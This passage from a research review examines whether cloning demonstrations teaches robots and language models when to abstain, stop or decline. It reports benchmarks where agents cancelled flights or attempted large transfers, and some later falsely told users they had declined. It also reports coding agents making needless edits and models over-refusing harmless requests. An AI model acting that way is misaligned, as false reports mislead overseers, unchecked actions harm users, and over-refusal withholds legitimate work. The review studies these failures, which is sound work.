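*DeRail* (2026) tried a more flexible approach with OpenVLA-OFT. The model's training data included demonstrations of the instruction "remain still", starting from robot positions spread over the workspace. In the test, the instruction changed to "remain still" after the robot had begun an ordinary task. The robot continued to move substantially, even though the software discarded any actions left over from the chunk generated before the change.

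The tests differ in one important way, which may explain why the results seem to conflict even though Liu and colleagues used the same kind of policy. Their robot was given the forbidden instruction throughout, with matching images from the middle of the task. The robot in *DeRail* had to respond to a new instruction when the scene suggested carrying on. GR00T's predictions hardly depended on the instruction by step 75, and if OpenVLA-OFT behaves the same way, a spoken "stop" may have little effect on a robot in mid-task. No experiment has yet compared the two training methods directly.

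### From listed tasks to unlisted ones

The drop to 1.3% applies to a selected set of tasks. Liu and colleagues first checked whether a scripted hold would stop each task without an accident, and left out the tasks where it wouldn't. A robot that is already pouring water, for example, would go on pouring if it froze. They acknowledge that some situations call for a controlled movement instead, such as putting the object down.

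Even on the selected tasks, the robot did not always keep holding still. Almost all the remaining failures came from one task, in which the robot holds a bowl picked up from between a plate and a small dish. After a midway takeover, it completed this task in 27.5% of runs within 220 steps and in 37.5% within 440. With a scripted hold, it never completed the task.

The team used a single training seed, and results differed a lot across the three seeds Jang and colleagues used. But luck alone is an unlikely explanation, because each of the eleven forbidden tasks had its own training run and the method worked in nearly all of them. The lack of tests on a real robot is a bigger gap. Song and colleagues do report successful real-world trials of their system, and the refusals in *HazardArena* worked at least as well on a real arm as in simulation, so it is reasonable to expect refusals of named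 tasks to carry over to hardware. Cheap motors and poor lighting may still make it harder for the robot to stay precisely in place.

Extending the results to unlisted cases is much harder to justify. Liu and colleagues' method starts from demonstrations of the task it is meant to prevent. From a normal start, the policy still held when the instruction was reworded or the image colors were made warmer, but a reworded request is still a request for the listed task. When Jang and colleagues tested a different reason to hold, an absent object, the effect of their hold training disappeared completely. A policy that has learned not to put the bottle on the rack probably hasn't learned anything about putting it on a hot stove.

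Liu and colleagues also found one encouraging exception in a policy with a hidden fault. Whenever a particular box was on the table, the robot tended to carry it to a set place. After hold training, it did this in none of the takeovers, down from 87.5%, and it succeeded in 96% of ordinary runs without the box. The robot had to act or hold on the same instruction depending on what was in view, which is close to what the cup robot has to learn from an open hand. However, the takeovers began with the gripper already touching the box, so the cue was hard to miss.

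The examples of holding still in these experiments also come from engineers, who chose which tasks were forbidden and how often the examples appeared. The experiments show that cloning can pass on restraint that somebody has written down, but not whether it passes on an expert's own judgment, which relies on reasons nobody has written down.

The holds are also permanent, so once the robot has declined or stopped, it should stay that way until the run ends. A handover is harder because the robot has to hold and then move. In one of Xu and colleagues' tasks, the robot must wait until a person has picked a block and then fetch a matching one. The instruction doesn't change when the wait ends, so the robot has to judge from the person's behavior when to move. A fair test would start from a correct hold, have the person reach out in half of the runs, and count both the robots that moved too early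 and the ones that never moved.

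## Do language models learn from demonstrations when to decline or stop?

Language models allow a cleaner test than robots do because text datasets can include refusals. Researchers can train copies of one model on the same kind of question, vary how many of the example answers are refusals, and check whether the copies decline more often, on the right questions, or both.

### Training on answers alone

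In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on factual questions and let them abstain when unsure. Qwen abstained on 32.5% of the questions and Llama on 6.0%. As a baseline, the team then fine-tuned both models on 19,200 questions of the same kind, each paired with its correct answer. After that, neither model abstained at all, either on the original questions or on three other test sets.

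No example in the training data discouraged abstaining, but as training made answers more probable, it made "I don't know" less probable. Qwen's right answers rose from 23.0% to 30.1% of all questions and its wrong answers from 44.5% to 69.9%, so most of the lost abstentions became errors. Cloning an expert who never needs to decline can therefore remove a learner's existing tendency to decline.

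### Relabeling by what the learner knows

R-Tuning, a method from 2024, adjusts the training labels to what the model knows, which it estimates by checking how consistently the model answers the training questions. Where the model is uncertain, R-Tuning replaces the correct answer with "I don't know", then fine-tunes the model on the relabeled set. The model still learns by imitation, but the refusals it imitates reflect the limits of its own knowledge instead of the expert's.

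Gao and colleagues tested R-Tuning as well. The table shows Llama before and after, with the last column worked out from their figures.

| Test questions | Abstained | Right, out of all questions | Right, out of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions like those in training | 6% → 57% | 39% → 25% | 41% → 57% |
| Trivia | 1% → 36% | 72% → 55% | 73% → 86% |
| Biomedicine | 0.3% → 66% | 56% → 28% | 56% → 81% |
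| Multiple-choice questions | 0.3% → 88% | 82% → 10% | 82% → 84% |

If the model had abstained at random, its score on the questions it still answered would have stayed the same. In the first three rows that score rose by 14 to 25 points, so the model was abstaining mostly where it would have been wrong. On the multiple-choice questions the score rose by only about two points, although the model abstained on 88% of them. It was still abstaining there, but almost regardless of whether it would have been wrong. The format is a likely cause, because the training questions didn't offer a list of options. Qwen did better on the same test, abstaining on 45% of the questions and raising its score on the rest from 89% to 96%.

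Even on familiar questions, Llama gave far fewer right answers than before. The method probes the model only once, before fine-tuning, so the labels may no longer fit the trained model.

### Copying a teacher's refusals

More often, a stronger model writes the refusals. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to use a search tool to answer questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages. The teacher, an open model with about 120 billion parameters, wrote 5,000 example runs. The team trained four versions of the Qwen model, on sets in which 0%, 10%, 20% and 30% of the examples ended in a refusal. On the test questions, these versions refused 0%, 10.9%, 13.1% and 10.7% of the time, respectively.

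The paper treats this plateau as a failure to learn when to abstain, but the figures are also consistent with the clone having learned this. A clone that had learned only how often to refuse should have refused about three times as often when trained on 30% refusals as on 10%. If it had instead learned a condition, such as "refuse when the searches turned up nothing on the subject", it would refuse as often as that condition came up in the test, regardless of how many examples it had seen.

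When refusals made up 10% of the training data, wrong answers fell from 47.0% to 36.6% of all questions, while right answers fell only from 53.0% to 52.5%. Refusing the same number of questions at random would have lowered right answers by nearly six points. The student apparently learned to refuse mostly questions it would have got wrong, but it refused too few of them, since it still answered more than a third of all questions wrongly. One would expect this from a student copying a teacher who knows more. However, the figures come from separate training runs, so small differences between them mean little.

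### Reasons that are in plain view

Teacher and student have more equal access to the reason for declining when it is in the question itself. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, studied questions that are clear but have no answer, such as a request for the value of x² + y when y is never defined. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on 4,600 examples in which a larger model either answered the question or said "I don't know" and named what was missing. They also trained versions with reinforcement learning. On unanswerable questions, the reward was 0.3 for abstaining and another 0.7 for correctly naming what was missing. On answerable questions, it was 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for abstaining.

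| Training | Declined unanswerable questions | Named what was missing | Declined answerable questions | Answerable questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 9.4% | 0.6% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| Examples only | 51.9% | 37.0% | 17.3% | 55.4% |
| Rewards only | 65.1% | 8.5% | 12.5% | 53.3% |
| Examples, then rewards | 68.1% | 55.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |
| Many more examples, no rewards | 78.4% | 63.6% | 24.1% | 47.1% |

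The untrained model declined answerable questions twice as often as unanswerable ones. Imitation alone corrected this, raising refusals of unanswerable questions by more than 42 points and slightly reducing refusals of answerable ones. A general increase in caution would have raised both, so the model had learned something about when to decline.

Training with rewards alone produced more refusals than training on the first set of demonstrations, but the model rarely gave the right reason for refusing. It learned to do that mostly from demonstrations, and rewards then improved the skill. The version trained on many more demonstrations, without rewards, declined more unanswerable questions than the other four versions. Liang and colleagues count its lower accuracy on answerable questions against it. It scored ten points below the version trained on demonstrations and then rewards, but needless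 refusals account for less than four of those points and wrong answers account for the rest.

These results may slightly overstate how well imitation works, because the test questions came from the same collections as the training examples and a model had prepared both in the same way. When Liang and colleagues tested the version with both kinds of training on a question set it hadn't trained on, refusals of unanswerable questions rose only from 30.0% to 40.1%.

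### What rewards add

The reinforcement learning methods in these studies have the model attempt a question several times, then raise the probability of the attempts that score above the group's average. How much restraint this teaches depends heavily on the scoring and on how the model behaved before this training.

In one approach to their search task, Zhang and colleagues mixed unanswerable questions into training. This made a model that started reinforcement learning without any example runs much more cautious. With 30% unanswerable questions, it refused 52.2% of the test questions, all of which had answers, and its right answers fell from 47.2% to 30.5%. A model that had first copied the teacher's runs refused only 1.8% of the test questions, and its accuracy didn't drop.

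A likely reason is that training can't reward a response the model hardly ever gives. *KARL* first trained one version of its model with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, until the model stopped abstaining. It then switched to a reward that favored abstaining on questions the model couldn't answer. The model never resumed abstaining, because none of its attempts was an abstention that could be rewarded. The choice of demonstrations therefore matters even when rewards are supposed to teach restraint.

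The opposite collapse, in which the model abstains on everything, is also common. When every attempt at a hard question is either wrong or an abstention, abstaining scores above the average attempt as long as it earns even slightly more than a wrong answer. Early in training there are many such questions, so the model may learn to always abstain before it learns which questions it can answer. In the search task, a fixed reward of 0.05 for refusing was enough to make a model trained without example runs refuse 99.9% of the time.

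Zhang and colleagues avoid a fixed reward. They first measure how often a version trained without abstention gets each training question right. If that share is p, the basic reward for refusing the question is

r = 1 − p^γ,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that they call the courage factor. Answering earns p on average, so refusing pays when r is larger than p. With γ = 1, it pays for questions the model gets right less than half the time. With γ = 0.2, the setting that worked best, the break-even point is about 25%. For a question the model gets right one time in ten, refusing earns 0.37 and answering 0.10. For one it gets right half the time, refusing earns only 0.13. The software also lowers the reward whenever the model refuses more than these estimates predict and raises it whenever the model refuses less.

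The table compares the main versions that had copied the teacher first.

| Training after copying the teacher | Refused | Right, out of all questions | Right, out of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for refusing | 1.2% | 55.2% | 55.9% |
| Fixed reward of 0.2 | 23.9% | 48.8% | 64.9% |
| Fixed reward of 0.8 | 44.1% | 42.6% | 74.7% |
| Adaptive reward, γ = 0.2 | 19.2% | 52.9% | 66.2% |

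The adaptive reward lowered wrong answers by about 16 points and correct answers by 2.3 points. The fixed reward of 0.2 lowered wrong answers by about the same amount, but it lowered correct answers by 6.4 points. The adaptive reward did better because the model chose more accurately which questions to refuse, not because it refused more often. The evidence covers one small model and one type of task.

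*KARL* estimates the limits of the model's knowledge during training instead of beforehand. If at least one attempt in a group of attempts at the same question is right, the question counts as known, and wrong answers and abstentions both score −1. If none is right, abstaining scores +1. In an opening stage, half the questions use the plain reward for right answers, so that groups containing only errors and abstentions don't push the model toward abstaining. On questions like those in training, Llama then abstained on 40.6% and got 42.7% right, compared with 38.7% right before training. On the multiple-choice test where R-Tuning had failed, it abstained on 9.1% and got 80.0% right.

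Counting a model as knowing an answer if it gets one attempt right is a lenient standard. Given eight attempts at a question, a model with a 10% chance of guessing right each time has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once, in which case training would penalize it for abstaining. A stricter test would be better for a model used in a hospital.

### A refusal that depended on an instruction

A model trained to decline may still do so only when the prompt tells it that it can. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they removed the instruction from every test prompt, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero, even though half of its training prompts had also lacked the instruction.

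Imitation probably didn't cause this failure. The paper says only that the team "fine-tuned" the model for this test, but its main method uses reinforcement learning without first training on example responses. The reward was 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer. The robots that learned to hold still only for inputs that didn't look like commands were trained on demonstrations, and they too learned a convenient cue instead of the intended reason, so changing the training method doesn't by itself remove the risk of learning the wrong cue.

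Wang and colleagues recommend that developers put the instruction in the system prompt, the standing text a model receives before a user's request. This is sensible for a question-answering service, but it means the restraint comes partly from whoever writes the prompt.

### Agents that act when they should stop

Commercial agents are harder to interpret. Their developers combine imitation with reinforcement learning, so nobody can attribute an agent's mistakes to cloning alone. Tests of these agents are still useful because they show whether the whole training process produces restraint.

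The AgentAbstain benchmark, by Liu and colleagues, pairs each task with a near-identical one that the agent should decline. Across 17 models, mean accuracy was 80.6% on tasks the agent should do and 59.1% on those it should decline. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at declining, with 79.0% against 76.5%. Gemini 3 Flash had the largest gap in the other direction, with 91.7% on tasks it should do and 43.6% on those it should decline.

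If a model could do the valid version of a task, it was, if anything, slightly less likely to decline the faulty version. Newer models weren't consistently better at declining. Accuracy at abstaining rose between generations by 13 points in the Claude family and 22 points in the Gemini family, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at abstaining. Greater ability alone therefore doesn't determine how well a model abstains, and developers' training choices probably matter. These models were all available by May 2026, so the exact scores will soon be out of date.

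Results varied widely with the reason for abstaining. Agents did best when they lacked a necessary tool, getting both versions right in 67% of pairs, and worst when sources contradicted each other, at 28%. When the user's own requirements conflicted, they completed 90% of the valid tasks but declined only 41% of the impossible ones. Their accuracy at abstaining was about the same when the task was to change something (58.5%) as when it was to write a report (61.8%), though a careful person would take more care before changing something.

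Some faults appear only after the agent has started work. In tasks with such faults, 74% of the failures to abstain happened after a tool's output had revealed the problem to the agent. In one task, seven models canceled a customer's flight before detecting that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In another, three models tried to send a $5 million bank transfer, which failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money.

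In 2.6% of the runs that called for abstention, the agent took the harmful step or delivered the faulty result and then told the user that it had declined. In another 17.8%, it took no critical action but never told the user, which the benchmark counts as a failure. Detecting the false claims requires comparing the agent's final message with its actions.

### Bug reports about bugs that are already fixed

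People often report software bugs that someone has already fixed, and a coding agent should then leave the program alone. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do this on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark on which Li and colleagues had tested their DAgger-trained agents. The researchers applied the correct fix in advance and let the agents add tests or comments without penalty. Five models, running in four kinds of agent software, made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases.

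The wording of the request strongly affected how often GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone. It did so 60.5% of the time when given only the bug report, 36.5% when the prompt told it to edit the code, and 88.5% when the prompt told it to reproduce the bug first and make no changes if the bug was gone. More time to reason made little difference.

The same study also included the opposite test, using 150 bugs that a weaker model had tried and failed to fix, with its faulty patches left in place. In these cases the agent should change the code, so leaving it alone is an error.

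| Model and prompt | Left fixed code alone (right) | Left faulty code alone (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, bug report only | 65.0% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, told it may abstain | 80.5% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, bug report only | 60.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, told it may abstain | 88.5% | 93.6% |

Both models left the code alone more often when it was still broken than when it had been fixed. The comparison isn't quite fair, because bugs that a weaker model failed to fix are probably hard to diagnose. Even so, nothing suggests that either model's restraint depended much on whether the code worked. They may have been reacting to the recent patch. The better prompt made the agents leave both fixed and broken code alone more often, so it made them more reluctant to edit without making them better at telling when an edit was needed. Testing only the fixed code would have made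 the prompt look successful.

Permission to abstain made Claude Sonnet 4.6 more likely to leave the code alone when a bug was already fixed, but had almost no effect on how often it recognized the fix. When the prompt only told it to reproduce the bug first, it recognized in 79.5% of runs that the bug was fixed, but left the code alone in 65.5%. When the prompt also allowed it to abstain, those figures were 81.0% and 80.5%.

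Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning is the cause, because the tasks developers use for it nearly always require a change to the code, but they didn't test this. Supervised training on runs that passed the tests also rarely includes examples where the right choice is to leave the code unchanged.

### Judging a source useless and searching again

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, October 2026) tested what an agent concludes separately from what it does. The researchers gave agents a search tool that could fail without warning and return paragraphs about unrelated subjects. Each agent had eight actions to search and then answer. After each result, the researchers asked a copy of the agent whether the result was useful, so that the question couldn't influence the real run.

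The agents called a failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped to answer on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and stopped to answer on only one. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

Here stopping means giving up on the tool and answering from memory, which is a different kind of restraint from declining a request. Even when the prompt stated the limit of eight actions, the smaller models mostly waited until the last action to answer. Doubling the limit moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth, with no gain. The extra searches are easier to defend under the basic prompt, which didn't mention the limit.

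To find out what stopping depended on, the team compared two groups of runs at the same step. In the first, the agent had judged every result so far useless. In the second, the latest result was useless but an earlier one had been useful. An agent that weighs its evidence should stop more often in the first group, where the evidence against the tool is stronger. Without help, the four open models stopped 2 to 11 percentage points less often in that group. Showing the smaller models a running count of their useless results didn't change the pattern.

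Claude Sonnet 5, the newest model in these experiments, did better. In a similar comparison, based on when the tool had failed, it stopped 12 percentage points more often after the longer failure, but it still used up all its actions on 45% of the questions where it had seen five useless results in a row. Search-R1, an agent trained to search with reinforcement learning, showed no tendency to stop more often after a longer failure.

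The agents stopped reliably in response to the evidence only when a rule in the surrounding software enforced it. After five useless results in a row, the software removed every option except answering. When the tool never recovered, this rule raised Claude Sonnet 5's success from 40% to 51%. So the agents had the information they needed to stop but did not act on their judgment. This resembles the behavior of the driving clones that repeated their last action, although the experiment does not show that the cause is the same.

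### Refusing too much

A model can also refuse requests that it should carry out. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) summarizes two benchmarks of this error. XSTest found that some models refuse clearly safe requests because they resemble unsafe ones. OR-Bench, a larger collection of harmless requests that cautious models tend to refuse, found that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. In both cases the models have learned to refuse, but they do so too broadly, much as R-Tuning made Llama abstain on multiple-choice questions it could answer.

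Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that developers' incentives mostly push agents to continue rather than decline or stop. Human raters tend to prefer confident responses that complete the task, and training on their ratings passes that preference on. Benchmarks also reward finishing the task. If a required detail is missing, an agent that guesses may score, while one that asks uses up turns and may run out. According to another evaluation they cite, web-agent benchmarks give no points for abstaining and don't lower an agent's score for leaking someone's credit card details.

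Scoring can also accidentally reward doing nothing. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, a program that always returned an empty response scored 38%, more than GPT-4o. A high score there could mean that the agent did nothing, a problem that paired tasks avoid.

Recorded demonstrations have a similar gap because they show only the outcome of what the expert did. If an expert asked a clarifying question and the task then went well, the recording doesn't show whether the question was necessary. A model that copies such runs may learn to ask needlessly. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) filled in the missing outcomes for 1,036 decision points in a simulated environment. They copied the environment at each point and tried every kind of action available there: asking the user, looking something up, making a change that can be undone, or making one that can't. Comparing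 the outcomes can show whether a question was necessary. But the team ran each option only once, and a single lucky or unlucky run can make the worse of two choices look better.

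## Can caution be added to a clone or inferred from what the expert avoided?

If demonstrations don't teach a system when to hold back, developers can try to add caution separately. They can set a confidence threshold, have the system ask for help, infer prohibitions from what the expert avoided, or use the clone to restrain a system that pursues a reward. Each method relies on an assumption that developers can't confirm from the demonstrations, such as one about how burdensome a request for help is or what the expert was trying to achieve.

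### Acting only when confident

Suppose a wrong action costs 1, a right action costs nothing and abstaining costs c. If the system is right with probability p, acting costs 1 − p on average, so it should act only if

p ≥ 1 − c.

This is Chow's rule, which *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) credits to a 1970 paper. If c is 0.2, for example, the system needs a confidence of at least 80% to answer, so it answers at 88% just as it does at 96%. Rewards for abstention involve the same trade-off. Under the scoring that Kang and colleagues used, c is 0.4, which gives their 60% threshold.

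The rule can help when the clone lacks a fact that the expert had. In the version of the cup task where the robot can't hear people say "hang on", a perfect clone gives "hand over" a probability of 90% every time. If a spill is 20 times as bad as a question, the threshold is 95%, so the robot always asks. It still can't tell who is unready without asking, but over 100 handovers, the questions are as bad as five spills and prevent ten.

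However, a clone's probability measures how likely the expert is to take an action, which may differ from how likely the action is to be right. If the operator passes a vase on the left half the time and on the right half the time, the clone has only 50% confidence in either route, so the rule stops it unnecessarily. During the 84-frame wait, by contrast, the clone has 98.8% confidence in holding, so the rule would never prompt it to check whether it was time to move.

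A clone's confidence is least reliable in unfamiliar situations. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. Training fits the clone's probabilities to the recorded situations, and elsewhere they depend on how the model extrapolates. Suppose a simple clone's log-odds of handing over a cup are zero when a hand reaches the edge of the table and rise by 2 for every centimeter beyond it. A hand 3 cm past the edge gives a probability of 99.8%. A toddler who lunges 20 cm across the table gives practically 100%, although no recording shows anything like it, so no confidence threshold would stop the clone from handing over the cup.

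Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, let the cost of abstaining depend on who takes over. People make mistakes too, so the system should pass on a case only if the person is at least as likely to be right:

max_y P(Y = y | x) ≤ P(M = Y | x).

Here x is the case, Y the right answer and M the person's answer. If the system's best answer is 70% likely to be right, it should defer to someone who is right on 95% of such cases but not to someone who is right on 60%.

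Mozannar and Sontag train a single network with an extra output for "defer". Its loss is the log loss on the right answer, plus a log loss on "defer" that counts only when the person was right. Training can then focus on the cases that the person doesn't handle well. With 2,000 training images and a simulated expert who knew half of the ten categories, the combined system got about 70% right, compared with 62% for a method that trained two models separately and compared their confidence. In a test with real people's labels, the gain was smaller, 96.3% against 95.1%. The system also passed 48% of the images to a person, compared with 21% for the other method, and the accuracy figures don't account for that extra work.

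This method needs correct answers that don't come from the expert. Behavioral cloning treats the expert's action as the correct answer, so the expert is always right and the system would always defer. Adding a fixed penalty for each question to the expert prevents this, but it also turns the rule back into Chow's.

### Asking when plausible experts disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, propose an imitator that keeps several models of the expert and asks the expert for help when the models disagree. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the expert to choose.

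Suppose two models of the cup robot's operator are still plausible:

| | Act | Hold | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| Model B | 0.2 | 0.8 | – |
| Equal average of the two | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Minimum of the two | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

An imitator that averaged the models' probabilities would act slightly more than half the time and never ask. Using the lower of the two probabilities for each action makes it ask 70% of the time. If both models instead gave each action a probability of 0.5, the minimums would add up to one and it wouldn't ask at all. The operator's habit of passing the vase on either side therefore doesn't make the imitator ask, because both models assign the same probabilities to the two normal routes.

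The imitator starts with several models of the expert, each with a weight. Whenever the expert chooses an action, the models that predicted it well gain weight. The imitator then ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and an α of 0.2, it keeps the first two, because the third would need a weight of at least 0.2. A smaller α keeps more models and leads to more questions.

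If the true model of the expert starts with weight w, it stays among the plausible models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. As long as it does, the lowest probability that any plausible model gives an action can't exceed the expert's own, so the imitator never chooses by itself an action the expert would never take, even in a new situation. It also asks before it acts, whereas DAgger's labels can arrive after an accident such as spilled tea. And it doesn't rely on a human to notice the danger and take over.

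Cohen and colleagues also prove a theorem about rare events, such as a scald. Over a fixed number of steps, the imitator's chance of causing the event has an upper bound that goes to zero as the expert's chance of causing it does, apart from the small risk that the imitator drops the true model. The theorem doesn't require the environment to restart, so it covers a robot that can't start over after a mistake.

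The bound shrinks extremely slowly, though. In a toy example, the expert is a travel agent who picks restaurant features for three fussy clients, and a client quits once the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator considers 531,441 possible experts, with α set to 10⁻¹⁴. There were 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, and in most steps no client needed anything. The imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit.

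The theorems say almost nothing about a run of this size. They limit the expected sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, over all steps, to

|A| (24/w + 12) / α³,

where |A| is the number of actions. With 17 actions and equal starting weights, this is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The bound on rare events drops below 100% only for events that the expert would cause with a probability of less than about e^(−6 × 10¹⁹). The toy runs are encouraging, but the guarantee is informative only for events that the expert essentially never causes.

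The imitator also needs an expert who is always available, a list of models that includes the real expert, and an α suited to an unknown starting weight. Hidden information causes a different problem. If the models receive only the camera image, the plausible ones all converge on a 0.9 probability that the operator hands over the cup. The imitator then stops asking the expert and gives tea to people who have just said "hang on". Chow's rule would do better here, because it responds to an uncertain outcome even when all the models give the same probability.

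### Reading a prohibition into a detour

An expert who takes a longer route may be avoiding something. A learner needs information about what the expert would have gained from the shorter route to recognize this.

A hypothetical robot carries a tray across a table divided into six squares, in two rows of three. It goes from the front left square to the front right one, moving one square at a time, forward, backward or sideways, and never visiting a square twice. It has four possible routes. The direct one crosses the front middle square and takes two moves. The other three take four moves each, and only the one along the back row avoids the front middle square. The operator takes the back row in all three demonstrations.

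Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that an expert usually, but not always, chooses routes with a high reward:

P(route) = e^R(route) / Z,

where R is the route's reward and Z is the sum of e^R over all permitted routes. If each move costs one point, an operator who is free to use any square takes the back row only 9.6% of the time. The chance of doing so three times running is 0.09%. If the front middle square is forbidden, the back row is the only route left and the chance is 100%. The prohibition makes the demonstrations about 1,100 times more likely, so the method infers that the square is off limits.

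This conclusion depends on the assumed goal. Suppose the operator was also collecting empty cups, one from each back square, and each was worth three points. With no prohibition, the operator would take the back row 91% of the time, and the probability of doing so in all three demonstrations would be 75%. Forbidding the front middle square makes those three demonstrations only 1.3 times more likely. A learner that assumes the operator only wanted to save moves would therefore calculate strong evidence for a prohibition that doesn't exist.

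The method looks for the prohibition that removes the most probable routes without removing any that the expert took. Forbidding everything the expert didn't do would always fit the demonstrations best, so Scobee and Sastry add one prohibition at a time and stop when the next one hardly improves the fit. On a nine-by-nine grid with 100 demonstrations, they recovered a forbidden type of terrain, a forbidden move and a forbidden square. They missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left because the goal lay to the right, so hardly anyone would have made that move even if it were allowed. With fewer demonstrations, the method produced more false prohibitions.

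The researchers also tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. They estimated the volunteers' goal from people crossing the same space without the obstacle, so they didn't have to guess it. The method found the obstacle but also marked three free squares as off limits, so it mistook some harmless avoidance for a rule even with a goal learned from data.

Unlike cloning, this approach can use what the cup robot's operator never did as evidence. It can also treat a wait like a detour. If the assumed goal penalizes delay, a four-second wait suggests that moving sooner was forbidden, and comparing many waits might show that the rule depends on the person's hand. If the assumed goal ignores time, the wait is no evidence of a prohibition. The approach could also infer a false rule if the operator stopped to answer the phone.

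McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, extended the method to tasks with random outcomes, in which experts may differ in how much risk they accept. Other work tries to rely less on one assumed goal. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* uses demonstrators with different, unknown goals who all obey the same rules, such as drivers taking different routes. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, describe this method as keeping the learner's average behavior within mixtures of what the demonstrators did. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, estimate the shared rules and each expert's preferences together. In the table example, a second operator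 with no interest in the cups would help show whether the front middle square is really forbidden.

A team can also choose which demonstrations to collect. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes a method that picks starting points and goals that should reduce uncertainty about what is forbidden. For the cup robot, this would mean setting up scenes where handing over early is tempting.

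### Better alternatives that the expert passed over

In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (October 2026), Zhang, Chou and Chiu use the same idea to generate examples of forbidden behavior without performing it. They train a model to predict where actions lead, make small random changes to the expert's actions, and keep the variations that the model predicts will score higher than the original. They then train a second network to treat those variations as violations.

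A short proof supports this. Suppose the expert got the highest score the rules allow, and the learner can compute the score. Any variation that scores higher must then break a rule, because otherwise the expert could have done better within the rules. The score has to include what can still be earned afterward, since a shortcut may raise the score at first but prevent further gains.

In four simulated mazes, the regions that the method marked as forbidden overlapped the true ones by 0.71 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. The best earlier method scored 0.43, even though it also had data that could include violations. A simulated four-legged robot still broke the rule in 15 of every thousand steps, down from 82, and its task score was slightly higher.

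The method can rule out safe ground when the expert isn't quite optimal. In another test, Zhang and colleagues used one demonstration to locate a boundary whose general form they already knew. For one robot, they placed it at −2.98, close to the true position of −3. For another, whose demonstrations fitted the assumption of optimality less well, they placed it at −2.05, which put nearly a full unit of safe ground off limits. The method also assumes that the reward is known, and its imagined alternatives are only as accurate as the model that predicts their outcomes.

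Even with a perfect expert and a known goal, the inferred rule may describe the expert's abilities more than the hazard. Qadri and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, the learner recovers not only the failures but every situation from which the expert could no longer avoid one. A careful driver in a car with weak brakes avoids both hitting trees and approaching them fast, so safe demonstrations can't separate the two.

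Qadri and colleagues simulated two cars that had to avoid the same round obstacle. One could accelerate and turn about twice as hard as the other. From roughly 200 demonstrations for each car, the learner inferred a larger forbidden region for the less agile one. That region was close to the one where, according to a separate calculation, the car could no longer avoid the obstacle. Applying it to the agile car makes that car needlessly cautious. For the same reason, a light robot arm trained on a heavy one's demonstrations could learn to keep much farther from people than it needs to. The researchers suggest collecting demonstrations from systems with different abilities and forbidding only what all of them avoid.

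### Using the clone as a limit

Developers often train a system to earn a reward while penalizing it for straying from a clone. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, also used in on-policy distillation, here measured from the trained system to the clone. They hope the system will get better at the task but still avoid what a person would avoid.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under such a penalty:

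π(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) e^(R(a)/β),

where π₀ is the clone, R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the clone as a prior belief that the reward then updates. Suppose the cup clone gives "hand over" a probability of 1% when the person isn't ready, and R/β is 5 higher for handing over than for holding. The probability then rises to 60%. If the clone had given it exactly zero, it would have stayed at zero whatever the reward. The limit is therefore strict only about actions that the clone rules out entirely.

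A clone trained on log loss rarely gives any action zero probability. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that a careful imitator shouldn't, because in a new situation it can't be sure what the expert would refuse to do. Training a system to stay close to the clone therefore doesn't guarantee that it stays close to the expert. If the expert never takes an action and both the clone and the system take it 1% of the time, the system's divergence from the clone can be zero while its divergence from the expert is infinite.

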